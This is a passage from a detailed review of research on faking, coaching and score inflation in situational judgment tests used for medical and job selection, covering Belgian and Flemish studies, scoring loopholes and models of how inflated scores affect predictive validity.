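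The laboratory studies give this second explanation some support. The Belgian fakers scored far higher than the honest students, but their scores were unrelated to reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues' students faked on their first attempt, cognitive ability correlated .45 with their should-do scores and .32 with their would-do scores. That difference is in the same direction as among the medical school candidates, but with 104 students it could easily be due to chance.

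In the same experiment, students' would-do scores stayed well below their knowledge scores even when they tried to look good. Nguyen and colleagues speculate that someone who answers honestly the first time and fakes on a retest might end up with a would-do score close to their knowledge score. Their own students who answered honestly first raised their would-do average from 14.38 to 16.67 when they faked, which closed only a little over a third of the gap to the 20.72 they had earned by honestly saying what was best.

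Among these students, the two questions also ranked people more similarly under faking. The correlation between would-do and should-do scores was .48 when they answered honestly and .76 when they faked. Among the students who faked first, the correlation hardly changed (.37 when honest and .40 when faking), and they still scored almost 7 points higher on the should-do question while faking. It seems odd for a pretend applicant to mark one response as best and then admit to preferring another. Perhaps students who saw both questions side by side assumed that the experimenters wanted two different answers. Real candidates who see only the would-do question don't have that cue, and they want the place, so they may well raise their scores more than the students did.

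The evidence from selection therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Sullivan and colleagues make. When a place is at stake, the average would-do score moves most or all of the way to the average should-do score, but the candidates who score well on one question aren't necessarily the same ones who would score well on the other. Researchers would have to ask the same candidates both questions to find out how much the two groups overlap, and Lievens and colleagues asked each candidate only one.

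The finding on validity is harder to reconcile with the Belgian experiment, where faking lowered the correlation with grades to .09. In 2009, the would-do candidates' scores predicted as well as those of the should-do candidates, who had less need to fake. If the would-do candidates were faking on a scale similar to that in Belgium, one might expect their scores to have predicted worse. The two tests may have worked for different reasons. The Belgian test seems to have predicted grades largely because it measured conscientious habits, and students can know that they should plan their work without doing so. If a test for future doctors mainly measures whether they know how to handle a difficult conversation, candidates who can identify the right response have shown useful knowledge, even if they exaggerated in saying they would respond that way.

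## Does coaching teach the skill or only the test?

The Belgian students who faked often misjudged what the panel wanted, and a coach could perhaps have corrected them. A candidate who scores higher after coaching may have become better at dealing with people, or only at taking the test.

### Three ways to gain three points

In *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy*, Messick (1981) distinguished three ways coaching can affect a score. The controversy was about the SAT, the American college admission test, but the distinction applies to any test.

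Three hypothetical medical school candidates each raise their SJT score from 15 to 18 out of 30. Clara has learned a trick, such as always choosing the response in which the doctor asks a question, and is no better with patients than before. David was always good with patients, but the unfamiliar format made him nervous until he practiced. Emma has learned how to calm an upset patient.

Clara's new score overstates her skill. If some candidates learn such tricks and others don't, scores predict performance less well, which means validity falls. David's new score is more accurate than his old one, so coaching people like him raises validity. Emma's score is as accurate as it was before, because her skill rose along with it.

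The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) applies these outcomes to admission decisions near the cutoff. Without coaching, the school would have been right to reject Clara and Emma and wrong to reject David. With coaching, all three get in. David and Emma do well, but Clara struggles. Messick thought that gains like Clara's were only incidental on professionally made tests. According to the Carnegie essay, this is less certain because hardly anyone had studied how often each outcome occurs.

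An experiment could separate the three. Researchers would coach a random half of the candidates and later observe everyone with patients. If the coached half did better, the coaching taught the skill. If both halves did equally well, the coaching changed only the scores, and the researchers would still need to find out whether it made those scores more or less accurate. They could compare coached candidates with uncoached ones who had the same score and already knew the format. People like David should do as well with patients as those uncoached candidates, and people like Clara should do worse.

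Such experiments are hard to run because laboratory volunteers have little reason to care about their scores, as Buyse points out, and candidates in real selection decide for themselves whether to get coaching.

How long coaching takes is a rougher clue, since people can learn a trick in a minute but usually need longer to learn a skill. Messick and Jungeblut (1980), in *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT*, found that programs with more contact hours tended to produce larger gains, with rank correlations above .7 for both the verbal and mathematics sections. This suggests that the programs taught skills more than tricks, although Messick and Jungeblut found many flaws in the studies they reviewed.

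### Gaining points from the scoring rule

Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006), in *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests*, studied coaching on two SJTs developed for possible use in college admissions. They devised strategies for raising scores on each test and taught them to undergraduates through a video program modeled on commercial coaching. Coached students scored .24 standard deviations higher than uncoached students on the College Student Questionnaire, but .22 lower on the Situational Judgment Inventory.

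The program taught students what a good answer to the College Student Questionnaire looks like and told them to avoid extreme ratings. Cullen and colleagues found that avoiding extreme ratings alone could raise a score by more than one standard deviation.

A loophole like this can arise when a test asks people to rate every response and takes off points for each step between their rating and the experts' average. Suppose students rate four responses to the missed deadline from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). Clara uses the ends of the scale, and another student marks 4 for everything without reading the question.

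| Response | Experts' average | Clara's rating | Points lost | Rating of 4 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for other ways to finish in time | 5.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Warn the supervisor | 5.0 | 7 | 2.0 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Work as many hours as it takes | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Hand in whatever is ready | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 7.5 | | 4.5 |

Clara agrees with the experts about which responses are good and which is bad, yet she loses more points than the student who didn't read the question. If the test squares each distance, the gap widens, with Clara losing 14.75 points and that student losing 5.75. The experts' averages lie towards the middle because experts disagree, and an average can be 7 only if every expert gives a 7. Even someone with excellent judgment therefore risks losing points by choosing ratings at the ends of the scale.

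Suppose a coach tells Clara to use only 3, 4 and 5. She rates the three good responses 5 and the bad one 3, and loses 1.5 points instead of 7.5. Her judgment hasn't changed, but the advice arguably makes her score more accurate, because her low score came from how she used the scale. The same advice also raises the score of a student who has no idea what to do about the deadline, even though that student has no more skill than before.

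Extreme ratings also cost the Dutch medical school applicants points under one scoring method, but other methods can close the loophole.

The coached students gained .24, far less than the loophole allowed, so many of them presumably didn't follow the advice consistently. Still, a test developed for college admissions was open to the kind of trick that Messick considered incidental.

Coaching can also work without exploiting the scoring rule. Buyse cites an experiment by Ramsay and colleagues (2003) in which a ten-minute explanation of the scored qualities raised SJT results by .34. The explanation told students what the test's developers value, but it was probably too short to change how the students behave.

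### Candidates who failed and tried again

In *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection*, Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012) made the first estimate of coaching's effect on a test used for real admissions decisions. They studied the Flemish entrance examination for medicine and dentistry, which candidates can take in July and again in August. About two thirds failed in July, and most of them retook it in August.

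Buyse's dissertation describes the analysis in more detail. A questionnaire about preparation went to everyone who had taken the examination in 2008 or 2009, and about half replied. The analysis covers 894 people who failed in July and returned in August. Between the two attempts, 218 of them paid for a course, either in person or online. The SJT had 30 questions, with these average scores:

| | July | August | Gain |
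|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for coaching (218) | 11.11 | 16.20 | 5.09 |
| Did not pay (676) | 12.52 | 14.74 | 2.22 |

The coached candidates initially scored lower than the uncoached candidates but later scored higher. They gained 2.87 points more, or .59 standard deviations. A researcher with only the August scores would have estimated the effect at .30, because the candidates who sought coaching were weaker to begin with.

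The coached and uncoached candidates may also have differed in ways that the July score doesn't capture. Lievens and colleagues therefore calculated a propensity score for each candidate, an estimate of how likely that person was to pay for coaching, from 46 variables including the parents' education, the financial burden of studying and the use of free preparation. They then compared each coached candidate with an uncoached one who had been about equally likely to pay. This lowered the estimate to .50, or to .53 when they counted only close matches.

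The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. People who do badly on a test tend to do better the next time without any help, because a bad result is partly bad luck. If people sought coaching because they scored low in July, they would have caught up somewhat anyway. But even if their whole July deficit was bad luck, they still finished .30 ahead of the others in August. Motivation is harder to rule out, since someone who pays for a course may also work harder at home.

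Coaching seemed to help more on the SJT than on the other parts of the examination. With matched candidates, the estimated effects were .50 for the SJT, .45 for the science test and .34 for the reasoning test. Buyse leaves open whether the SJT improvement was genuine, because this analysis has no data on how the candidates later dealt with patients.

Scores also rise when people retake a test. *Retest effects in operational selection settings* (Lievens, Buyse and Sackett, 2005) found that repeat candidates for the same examination improved by about a third of a standard deviation on the SJT and the science test, and by half a standard deviation on the reasoning test. Familiarity with the format, study between attempts and bad luck on the first attempt could all contribute.

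They also compared candidates who passed at the first attempt with candidates who needed two. At the same test score, those who passed the first time later did better in their studies. Partly inflated second scores could explain this, but the gap could also appear without inflation. If someone scores 12 and then 18, the 12 is a reason to expect less of them than of someone who scored 18 straight away. On the science test, second scores predicted performance better than first scores did. Inflation alone can't explain that, so some of the improvement on that test was probably like David's or Emma's.

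### Free practice and private tutors

In *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity* (2015), Stemig, Sackett and Lievens asked 1,085 people who took the Flemish examination for the first time in July 2008 how they had prepared for the SJT. The test's developers had published a free brochure with about ten practice items and answers. Medical schools, which compete for the students who pass, ran free information sessions where candidates could try sample items. Other candidates paid for websites or tutors.

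| Preparation | Share who used it | Difference in SJT score (d) |
|---|---|---|
| University information session | 41% | .51 |
| Sample items in the official brochure | 69% | .39 |
| Paid websites | 18% | .16 |
| Informal tutoring by friends or family | 40% | .12 |
| Free websites | 36% | .07 |
| Books | 20% | −.01 |
| Private tutor | 8% | −.19 |

Each figure compares people who used that kind of preparation with people who didn't. The differences were largest for the free official methods. Candidates who had attended an information session averaged 16.41 out of 30, and those who hadn't averaged 14.65.

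These candidates chose their own preparation, and those who went to information sessions tended to have better school records and more educated parents. Controlling for both reduced the difference only to .46 for the sessions and .37 for the brochure, but it can't remove the influence of diligence or enthusiasm, which nobody measured.

The odd result for private tutors may mean little. Only 78 candidates had a tutor, so chance could easily produce a gap of .19. Weaker candidates may also have been more likely to hire one, although controlling for school record and parents' education hardly changed the result. Stemig and colleagues add that tutors are unregulated and some may be incompetent.

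One difference is harder to explain. Paid coaching was associated with a gain of about .5 among repeat candidates, but among first-time candidates paid websites were associated with a gain of only .16 and tutors with a loss. Both studies cover the same examination, and both include 2008. Stemig and colleagues suggest that people who have just failed listen more closely to a coach, but they consider the discrepancy unresolved.

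The most useful methods all involved practice on items like those in the test. A candidate who studies ten items with their answers may learn how to treat patients or only which answers the panel prefers. The same doubt arises when developers train a language model on approved responses.

### Were the coached students better with people?

Some of the candidates went on to medical schools that taught courses in communication and other interpersonal skills. Exercises and exams in these courses typically required students to interact with other people, so the grades measure behavior more directly than the SJT does. Stemig and colleagues had these grades for 154 students.

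If coaching had taught the skill, coached students should have earned higher grades. Working through the official brochure was the only kind of preparation with a statistically significant link to grades. Students who had done so earned grades .42 standard deviations higher, after controlling for other preparation and background. Stemig and colleagues doubt that the brochure's ten sample items improved anyone's interpersonal skills. They think candidates who don't bother with an official brochure are probably unreliable in other ways too. They conclude that most coaching raises SJT scores without necessarily improving interpersonal skills.

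The data fit that conclusion, but they don't rule out that information sessions and private tutoring helped students in their courses. Students who had attended information sessions earned grades .34 standard deviations higher, though with so few students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about .7. For private tutoring the estimate was .74, just short of statistical significance, even though tutored candidates had scored lower on the SJT.

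There is also some reason to think the sessions taught more than tricks. All 154 students had passed the examination. If the sessions had only inflated scores, some attendees would have got in with weaker skills than their scores implied, and attendees should have earned slightly lower grades on average than the other students. The estimated difference was in the opposite direction. However, diligent students may have been more likely to attend, and the SJT was only one part of the examination, so inflated SJT scores would have lowered attendees' average grades only a little.

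Stemig and colleagues also report that coaching did not damage the test's validity. SJT scores correlated .169 with interpersonal grades, and .153 after accounting for all the kinds of preparation. It seems strange that coaching could raise scores without improving skills and still leave the test about as predictive.

Coaching can raise scores while barely changing how well they predict an outcome. Suppose half of all candidates, good and bad alike, learn a trick worth half a standard deviation. The order of the candidates within each half stays the same, and the total variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation) rises by only about 6 percent. A correlation of .169 would fall to about .164.

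A test can therefore be quite unfair even when the correlation doesn't show it. If admission depended on this test alone and 30 percent of candidates passed, roughly the pass rate in Flanders, about 39 percent of those who knew the trick would get in, compared with 21 percent of those who didn't.

The link between SJT scores and grades weakened slightly, from .169 to .153, after taking preparation into account, which roughly means comparing students who prepared in similar ways. If coaching had added error to the scores, this adjustment should have strengthened the link. A likely reason it didn't is that preparation was associated with better grades, so it accounted for a little of what the SJT seemed to predict.

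But this evidence is too weak to show that coaching is harmless. With 154 students, a correlation of .169 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .01 to .32, and a change of .016 is tiny compared with that uncertainty. Only students who had passed had grades, and their SJT scores varied less than the whole group's, which tends to lower the correlation. Correcting for this raises the correlation to .203 but doesn't make the estimate more certain.

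The calculation also can't show how well the test would have predicted grades if nobody had prepared for it. For a more direct comparison, Buyse suggests checking whether the SJT predicted less well once commercial coaching appeared. As far as she knew, no such coaching existed in Belgium when the candidates of 1999 to 2002 took the examination.

### Designing tests that are harder to coach

Not everyone accepts that SJTs are especially easy to coach. Patterson, Zibarras and Ashworth (2016), in *Situational judgement tests in medical education and training*, repeat an argument that Patterson and other colleagues made in 2013: the SJT is a method, and developers can build one that leaves less for a coach to teach. (Patterson and Ashworth work for a consultancy in selection and assessment.)

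They recommend asking what candidates should do, because they consider questions about what candidates would do easier to coach. They also favor complex scenarios, which make candidates engage with the situation instead of applying a simple rule. A student can mark 4 for everything without reading the question, but has no strategy that easy when asked to rank five plausible actions by appropriateness. Developers can also keep a large bank of items so that coaches can't predict which ones will appear.

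Patterson and colleagues also cite Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that tests built on expert judgments are less open to coaching. That conclusion comes from comparing two tests, which may have differed in other ways that mattered. Patterson and colleagues cite their own 2013 argument and the 2007 meta-analysis for the advantage of should-do questions. The main results of the meta-analysis concern what scores correlate with rather than how much coaching raises them.

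The Flemish examination already had several of these protections. Candidates had to choose the best response, medical experts had agreed on the scoring key, and candidates who had taken the test in July got a different version in August. Paid coaching was still associated with a gain of about half a standard deviation.

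## Why can someone know the right response and not act on it?

Candidates can learn from a coach which responses a panel prefers, but they know much of this already. Parents and teachers have told them since childhood that being helpful and fair is to their advantage, and they still don't always behave that way. Someone may know that an apology would end an argument but not apologize, because they are angry or care more about winning. On a test they can truthfully mark the apology as the best response, as Ben could with the missed deadline.

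Whether such a person deserves a high score depends on what the test is meant to measure. Lievens and Motowidlo (2016), in *Situational Judgment Tests: From Measures of Situational Judgment to Measures of General Domain Knowledge*, complain that researchers had studied how well SJTs predict performance at length but had paid little attention to why they predict it. They argue that SJTs measure knowledge of how to behave, much of which people acquire long before they apply for the job.

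### Implicit trait policies

The theory starts from the implicit trait policy, an idea that Motowidlo, Hooper and Jackson introduced in 2006. An implicit trait policy is the weight someone gives to a personality trait when judging how effective a response is. A person with a strong policy for agreeableness tends to rate agreeable responses as effective and disagreeable ones as ineffective. Researchers work out the weight from these ratings, without asking the person about agreeableness.

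Suppose a colleague has made a mistake in a report you wrote together, and a test asks how effective four responses would be, from 1 (very ineffective) to 7 (very effective). Grace is agreeable, while Frank and Henry are disagreeable.

| Response | Grace | Frank | Henry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to help correct the mistake (agreeable) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Mention it to the colleague in private (agreeable) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
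| Tell the whole team whose mistake it was (disagreeable) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Refuse to work with the colleague again (disagreeable) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average for agreeable minus average for disagreeable | 5 | 5 | −1 |

The last row is a simple measure of the policy. Frank and Grace get the same score, even though Grace would offer to help and Frank would tell the whole team. He may enjoy embarrassing people more than he values getting along with them. The test separates both of them from Henry, who is as disagreeable as Frank but believes that bluntness gets results.

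If most disagreeable people were like Frank, such a test would reveal nothing about agreeableness. Motowidlo expected many of them to be more like Henry, because people who have a trait are more likely to believe that expressing it is effective. The 2006 study partly supports this. People who described themselves as agreeable or extraverted gave those traits more weight when they judged responses, but the correlation for conscientiousness was not significant.

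Lievens and Motowidlo also report a 2014 study by Kell and colleagues, who tested whether medical students knew that helpful behavior is effective. The students' scores correlated .31 with self-rated agreeableness, .20 with skill in a role-played consultation and .22 with clinical performance in primary care, but only .04 with verbal reasoning.

With a correlation of .31 between agreeableness and test scores, many less agreeable students can still score well. If both follow a bell curve, about 40 percent of the less agreeable half of students would score in the top half on the test, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

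### SJTs as tests of general knowledge

Lievens and Motowidlo divide the knowledge behind SJT scores into job-specific knowledge and what they call general domain knowledge. People learn the first kind only by doing a particular job or one like it. A bank teller, for example, learns which complaints to pass on to the manager. General domain knowledge is knowing how expressing various traits can help or hurt, for example that customers usually calm down when someone is kind to them. People pick this up from their upbringing and schooling, and their personalities affect what they learn.

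In a 2010 study, Motowidlo and Beier split SJT scores into a part that mostly reflected general knowledge and a part that mostly reflected knowledge of the job. The two parts predicted job performance about equally well, which would explain how SJTs can predict the performance of applicants who have never done the work.

On this account, personality and reasoning ability affect what people know about behavior, but the test measures neither directly. That fits the modest correlations in the 2007 meta-analysis.

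This account also helps explain faking. Lievens and Motowidlo note that general domain knowledge resembles social desirability, since it includes knowing which actions are desirable. Candidates can therefore use the same knowledge to answer a should-do question honestly or to fake an answer to a would-do question. A language model could pick up this knowledge from text. Lievens and Motowidlo add that people can be taught it, and they acknowledge that tests designed around a single trait might be easier to fake and to coach people for. They call for more research on such tests in real selection.

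### Answering items without their situations

If general knowledge is enough, people should answer many SJT items correctly without reading the situation. Krumm, Lievens and colleagues tested this in *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* by deleting the situations and leaving only the response options.

One item in their teamwork test describes an argument with co-workers about who should do an unpleasant routine task. The options are to let the supervisor decide, take turns, let whoever arrives first choose, or pick someone at random and stick with that choice. Taking turns is the answer scored as correct, and it sounds fair even to someone who doesn't know what the argument is about.

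Krumm and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a test version with situations or one without them. In the first experiment, 436 students and working people took the teamwork test. In the second, 552 pilots answered items about flying, teamwork and integrity.

| | Students and working people | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 35 on teamwork | 10 each on flying, teamwork and integrity |
| Average score with situations | 20.64 | 19.68 |
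| Average score without situations | 17.67 | 16.52 |
| Items on which the situation gave no significant advantage | 46–71% | 43–63% |

The lower percentages come from the usual test of statistical significance, and the higher ones from a stricter test that corrects for the large number of comparisons. The stricter test makes real differences harder to detect, so more items appear to work without their situations. The lower figures are therefore more cautious, but even they may be too high, because in the first experiment the share of people who answered an item correctly could fall by several percentage points without the drop being statistically significant.

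People who took the teamwork test without the situations scored far above the roughly 9 of 35 items that random guessing would get right. But they still scored about .8 standard deviations lower than people who had read the situations, a difference almost as large as the Belgian students' gain from faking. Among the pilots, the difference was about 1.1 standard deviations. Without the situations, scores fell sharply on some items but hardly changed on many others.

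Krumm and colleagues expected the situation to matter most for the flying items, because it is hard to choose an airport without knowing what has gone wrong with the plane. By the usual test, situations helped on seven of the ten flying items, compared with five of the ten on teamwork and five on integrity, but the difference between the three topics was not significant. Situations mattered more when the options described actions that suited only particular circumstances. It made no significant difference whether the teamwork test asked what people should do or what they would do.

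In a third study, 40 people thought aloud while answering teamwork items without situations. When they drew on general ideas about what is effective, fair, practical or motivating, they chose the answer scored as correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when they didn't. Comparing the options with one another, for example to spot the odd one out, didn't significantly improve their answers.

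People can often find the credited answer from the options alone, without reading the situation. They do this mostly by recognizing behavior that generally helps a team, which is knowledge an employer may want. But a candidate can recognize the constructive option without imagining being in the situation, let alone feeling the anger or temptation that might lead them to act differently.

### Do the situations matter after all?

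Several psychologists published replies to Lievens and Motowidlo in 2016. McDaniel and colleagues called the evidence on what SJTs measure a "hot mess", which is a reason to doubt that any single kind of knowledge explains the scores. Other replies defended the role of the situation. According to *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria* (Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert, 2023), Brown and colleagues argued that differences in how people perceive a situation may be key to explaining which responses they favor.

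The drop in total scores in both of Krumm and colleagues' experiments supports this objection. So does *Putting Judging Situations Into Situational Judgment Tests*, in which Rockstuhl, Ang and colleagues showed people videos of encounters between coworkers from different cultures. They asked people what those in the videos were thinking, feeling and trying to achieve, as well as which response to choose. Among 132 university students, the quality of these interpretations helped predict how teammates later rated their work and helpfulness, even after accounting for their judgments of the responses.

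Lievens and Motowidlo cite the same research to support their own view. They agree that reading a situation well is valuable, but point out that ordinary SJTs don't require it. A candidate could misunderstand why a colleague is upset and still choose the sensible response on the test, but on the job might not notice that the colleague was upset at all. So people may also fail to act on what they know because, unlike Frank, who sees that kindness is needed and does nothing, they would gladly be kind but don't notice that anyone needs it.

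### Working out what the assessor wants

Knowing what usually works is different from knowing what a particular assessor is looking for. Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, call the second skill the ability to identify criteria, which they define as the ability to perceive correctly, while being assessed, what the assessment is about.

An interview question in *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?* (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2014) shows why this helps. You return from a holiday to more than 100 unread emails, a pile of letters and several client meetings that day, and your boss urgently wants to see you. What do you do? The question is about organization. An interviewee who realizes this might describe reading the boss's email first, skimming the rest for urgent messages and asking less busy colleagues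 to help, which earns 5 points out of 5. Someone who thinks the question is about diligence might promise to work late until everything is done, which earns 3.

Researchers measure the ability by asking people after each question or exercise what they think it assessed. Raters then score how well these guesses match the intended qualities, from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match). Ingold and colleagues' interviewees averaged 1.46, so they often misjudged what a question assessed.

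In the studies that Kleinmann and colleagues reviewed, the ability to recognize what an assessment measures correlated between .23 and .49 with scores in assessment centers, interviews and personality inventories. It correlated only .20 to .30 with cognitive ability, so it is more than general cleverness. People who recognized what an interview was measuring also tended to do better in an assessment center (r = .34), so the ability carries over from one kind of assessment to another.

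The evidence for SJTs is weaker. Wang and colleagues gave a test of cooperativeness to 136 students and 154 employees in China, and asked after each item which quality it measured. People who identified the quality more often also scored higher, with correlations of about .3 in both groups. But every item measured cooperativeness, so anyone who noticed this once could give the same answer for the other items.

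*Does understanding what a test measures make a difference?* (Reznik, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) found a much weaker link in two larger studies. In the first, with 391 people and 55 items from five SJTs, the ability to tell what a test measures had only a small effect on answers. In the second, 491 people took a complete teamwork test. This ability had a small correlation with their answers when the instructions described low stakes, and none when they described high stakes.

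This is surprising, because high stakes should give people more reason to use the skill. One possible explanation is that SJTs list the responses. An interviewee has to invent an answer, and can get it wrong if they misunderstand what the question is about. On an SJT, people can often recognize the good response without naming the quality it expresses. Ordinary knowledge of good behavior may therefore matter more for faking an SJT than insight into what the assessor is looking for.

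### Why gaming can predict performance

Kleinmann and colleagues argue that the ability to identify criteria is useful at work, not only for gaming tests. Managers' tasks in particular are often ambiguous, and nobody spells out exactly what counts as doing them well. Working out what a boss or client wants gives an employee an advantage, just as working out what an interviewer wants helps a candidate.

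Ingold and colleagues tested this with 97 employed people who were practicing for future job applications. The participants went through a mock interview for a management trainee position, and their actual supervisors rated their work. Interview scores correlated .24 with these ratings. The ability to identify what the interview measured correlated .29, so it predicted job performance at least as well as the interview did. After controlling for this ability, the interview's correlation with performance fell to .19. The ability therefore seems to explain some of the interview's success in predicting performance, but not most of it.

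Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues (2015), in *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?*, compared this explanation with the more obvious one that people's stated intentions predict what they do. They put 101 students through a two-day selection simulation and found only moderate support for the intentions explanation, but full support for the one based on reading what the situation demands.

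When experimenters tell candidates what the assessors are looking for, candidates tend to score higher, but their scores can become less useful. In one experiment that Kleinmann and colleagues describe, performance in an assessment center correlated .62 with performance in a second one when candidates had to work out the criteria in both. When the first center revealed its criteria, the correlation was .34. Its scores no longer reflected differences in how well candidates could work out the criteria, a skill they still needed in the second center.

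But supervisors' ratings may make the skill look more valuable than it is. Someone who is good at guessing what assessors like may also be good at impressing a supervisor, and could get a better rating without doing better work. The correlation between test scores and ratings would then partly reflect success at pleasing people.

### When nobody is watching

The argument that gaming the test predicts job performance depends on the employee also wanting to meet the assessor's standards on the job, and on somebody noticing whether they do. An employer who wants integrity often can't be sure of either.

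The integrity test that Krumm and colleagues used includes an item about a new clerk in a clothing store. An experienced colleague explains that most employees sometimes take clothes home because the pay is so low, and that they look down on anyone who doesn't. At closing time she hands the clerk a scarf. The clerk can keep it and say nothing, take it and secretly return it later, politely decline, or say they never want to take any clothes.

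A candidate who steals can easily see that the employer considers keeping the scarf a bad answer. That candidate can give the right answer in the interview and still steal from the stockroom. Being good at reading what others want might even help a thief, who needs to know what the manager checks and when.

Implicit trait policies are also less useful here, because they indicate a trait only if people who lack it tend to have different beliefs about what works. If nearly everyone knows that an employer disapproves of theft, that knowledge can't distinguish honest clerks from dishonest ones. A subtler item might do better, since some dishonest people may sincerely believe that going along with colleagues is sensible. Lievens and Motowidlo list integrity among the areas where their approach still needs testing.

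*Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) offers some evidence that whether gamed answers predict performance better than honest ones depends on the kind of performance. Interviewees answered honestly in one condition and as job applicants in the other. Those who were better at identifying the interview's criteria improved their scores more when answering as applicants. The answers people gave as applicants predicted academic performance better than their honest answers did, but the honest answers better predicted contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues and other contributions beyond the core tasks of a job.

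A plausible reason is that students do well partly by working out what their examiners want, while helping colleagues depends more on being inclined to help. Inclination should matter even more when nobody is watching, but Buehl and colleagues didn't test this. Krumm and colleagues report that scores on the integrity test correlate substantially with several measures of job performance, but ordinary job ratings can't settle the question because a supervisor can't mark a clerk down for a theft that nobody noticed.

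## When does score inflation spoil a test's predictions?

An employer who hires by test score needs the scores to rank applicants roughly in the order of their later job performance. Faking and coaching both raise scores, but they don't always disturb that ranking. Whether they do depends largely on which applicants gain the extra points. Among the Belgian psychology students, the correlation between test scores and grades fell from .33 to .09 with faking, while the Flemish data on coaching showed hardly any loss of predictive power.

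### Equal gains and unrelated gains

If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, as Nguyen and colleagues pointed out. The correlation with job performance doesn't change either, because it depends only on where people stand relative to the average. But the employer's norms would still be wrong, as Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) note in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*. A pass mark set on honest answers would let too many people through.

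In practice, some people gain more than others. Suppose the size of the gain has nothing to do with the trait the test measures or with job performance. The gains then add variation to the scores but no information, and the correlation falls in proportion to the growth in the standard deviation:

new validity = old validity × (standard deviation of honest scores ÷ standard deviation of inflated scores)

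Score gains that are unrelated to both honest scores and the outcome have to vary a lot from person to person to ruin a test's predictions. If a test has a validity of .50 and its honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, gains with a standard deviation of .5 raise the variance of the scores from 1 to 1.25 and their standard deviation to 1.12, so validity falls to .45. If the gains vary as much as the honest scores do, validity is still .35.

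### Replacing habit with knowledge

Someone who fakes a would-do question may do more than add points to an honest score. They may stop reporting what they would do and mark what they think the panel wants. Let T be a person's own tendency, K their knowledge of the scoring key, and k the degree to which they replace one with the other. Their score is then

(1 − k)T + kK

At k = 0 the score reflects only tendency, and at k = 1 only knowledge. Suppose T and K are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and T correlates .50 with job performance while K correlates only .10. The validity of the score is

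(.50(1 − k) + .10k) ÷ √((1 − k)² + k²)

At k = .5, for example, that is .30 divided by .71, or .42.

| Degree of replacement (k) | Standard deviation of scores | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | .50 |
| .5 | .71 | .42 |
| .9 | .91 | .15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | .10 |

Predictive validity falls by .08 as score inflation goes halfway, and by another .27 from there to .9. The spread of the scores never exceeds what it would be if everyone answered honestly, so an employer who watched it for signs of trouble would see nothing alarming.

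The spread can shrink because the gains are now related to the trait. Each person gains k(K − T), so people gain most when they know much better than they act. Ben, who would hand in unfinished work but knows he shouldn't, gains a lot and Ana gains nothing, so replacement brings their scores closer together.

Tendency and knowledge are probably related in real people. The American students' honest would-do and should-do scores correlated .43, and including this correlation in the calculation lowers the validity at k = .5 from .42 to .35 but makes almost no difference at k = .9.

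How well K predicts performance matters far more. If knowledge of the key also correlated .50 with performance, complete replacement would leave validity at .50. This may be roughly true of the Flemish medical school candidates, whose would-do and should-do scores predicted equally well. Rosse and colleagues suggest that this correlation varies by job, because knowing what people like to hear may help someone who deals briefly with customers, but a bank examiner who gives the desired answer instead of the correct one is a danger. If K correlated −.10 with performance, validity at k = .9 would be −.04, so people with higher scores would tend to perform slightly worse.

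### What happened to the Belgian students' scores

Peeters and Lievens report both the correlations and the standard deviations, which can help distinguish these possibilities. Equal gains would have left the correlation at .33. Unrelated gains could have lowered it to .09 only if the standard deviation had grown about 3.7-fold, from 4.27 to nearly 16 points, but it shrank to 3.37.

Replacement fits better. If the students' knowledge of the key was unrelated to their grades and varied as much as their honest answers did, a fall from .33 to .09 would imply a k of about .78 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, close to the 3.37 that Peeters and Lievens found. Some of that agreement is luck, because nobody measured how much the students' knowledge of the key varied.

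Noisier answers are another possible explanation. Internal consistency, which is at best a rough guide for SJTs, fell from .62 among the honest students to .48 among the fakers. But by the usual formula, a drop of that size would lower a correlation of .33 only to about .29.

Peeters and Lievens did not fit these models, and their data are too limited to estimate k precisely. The difference between the two correlations is 2.15 times its standard error, just above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .17 to .47 for the honest students and from −.07 to .25 for the fakers. A true fall from .25 to .20 is within the margin of error and would imply a k of only about .43.

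The narrower spread is firmer evidence, at about 2.8 standard errors. Unrelated gains can only widen the spread, so they are a poor explanation whatever the true size of the fall. But the spread might have narrowed partly because the best answer to some items was obvious to everyone who looked for it.

### The dispute over personality tests

Psychologists have mostly debated how faking affects validity in personality questionnaires, which have been studied far more than SJTs. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) describes two main camps that disagree over how much faking matters. An earlier review, included in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), covered research up to May 2002 and found 18 studies of the question. Eight concluded that faking affected validity, and ten that it didn't.

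One problem is that the studies measured different things. In 1990, Hough and colleagues compared people whose answers looked accurate with people whose answers looked too good to be true. According to Morgeson and colleagues, fewer than a third of the comparisons showed a significant difference in validity. But the participants were military personnel, and Rosse and colleagues point out that they took the questionnaire after being sworn in. They already had the job, so the study is weak evidence about people who badly want one.

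In *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) pooled studies that used social desirability scales, which are meant to catch people who present themselves too favorably. Scores on these scales didn't predict job performance, and removing their influence from personality scores left the validity of those scores intact. They call the concern about social desirability a red herring.

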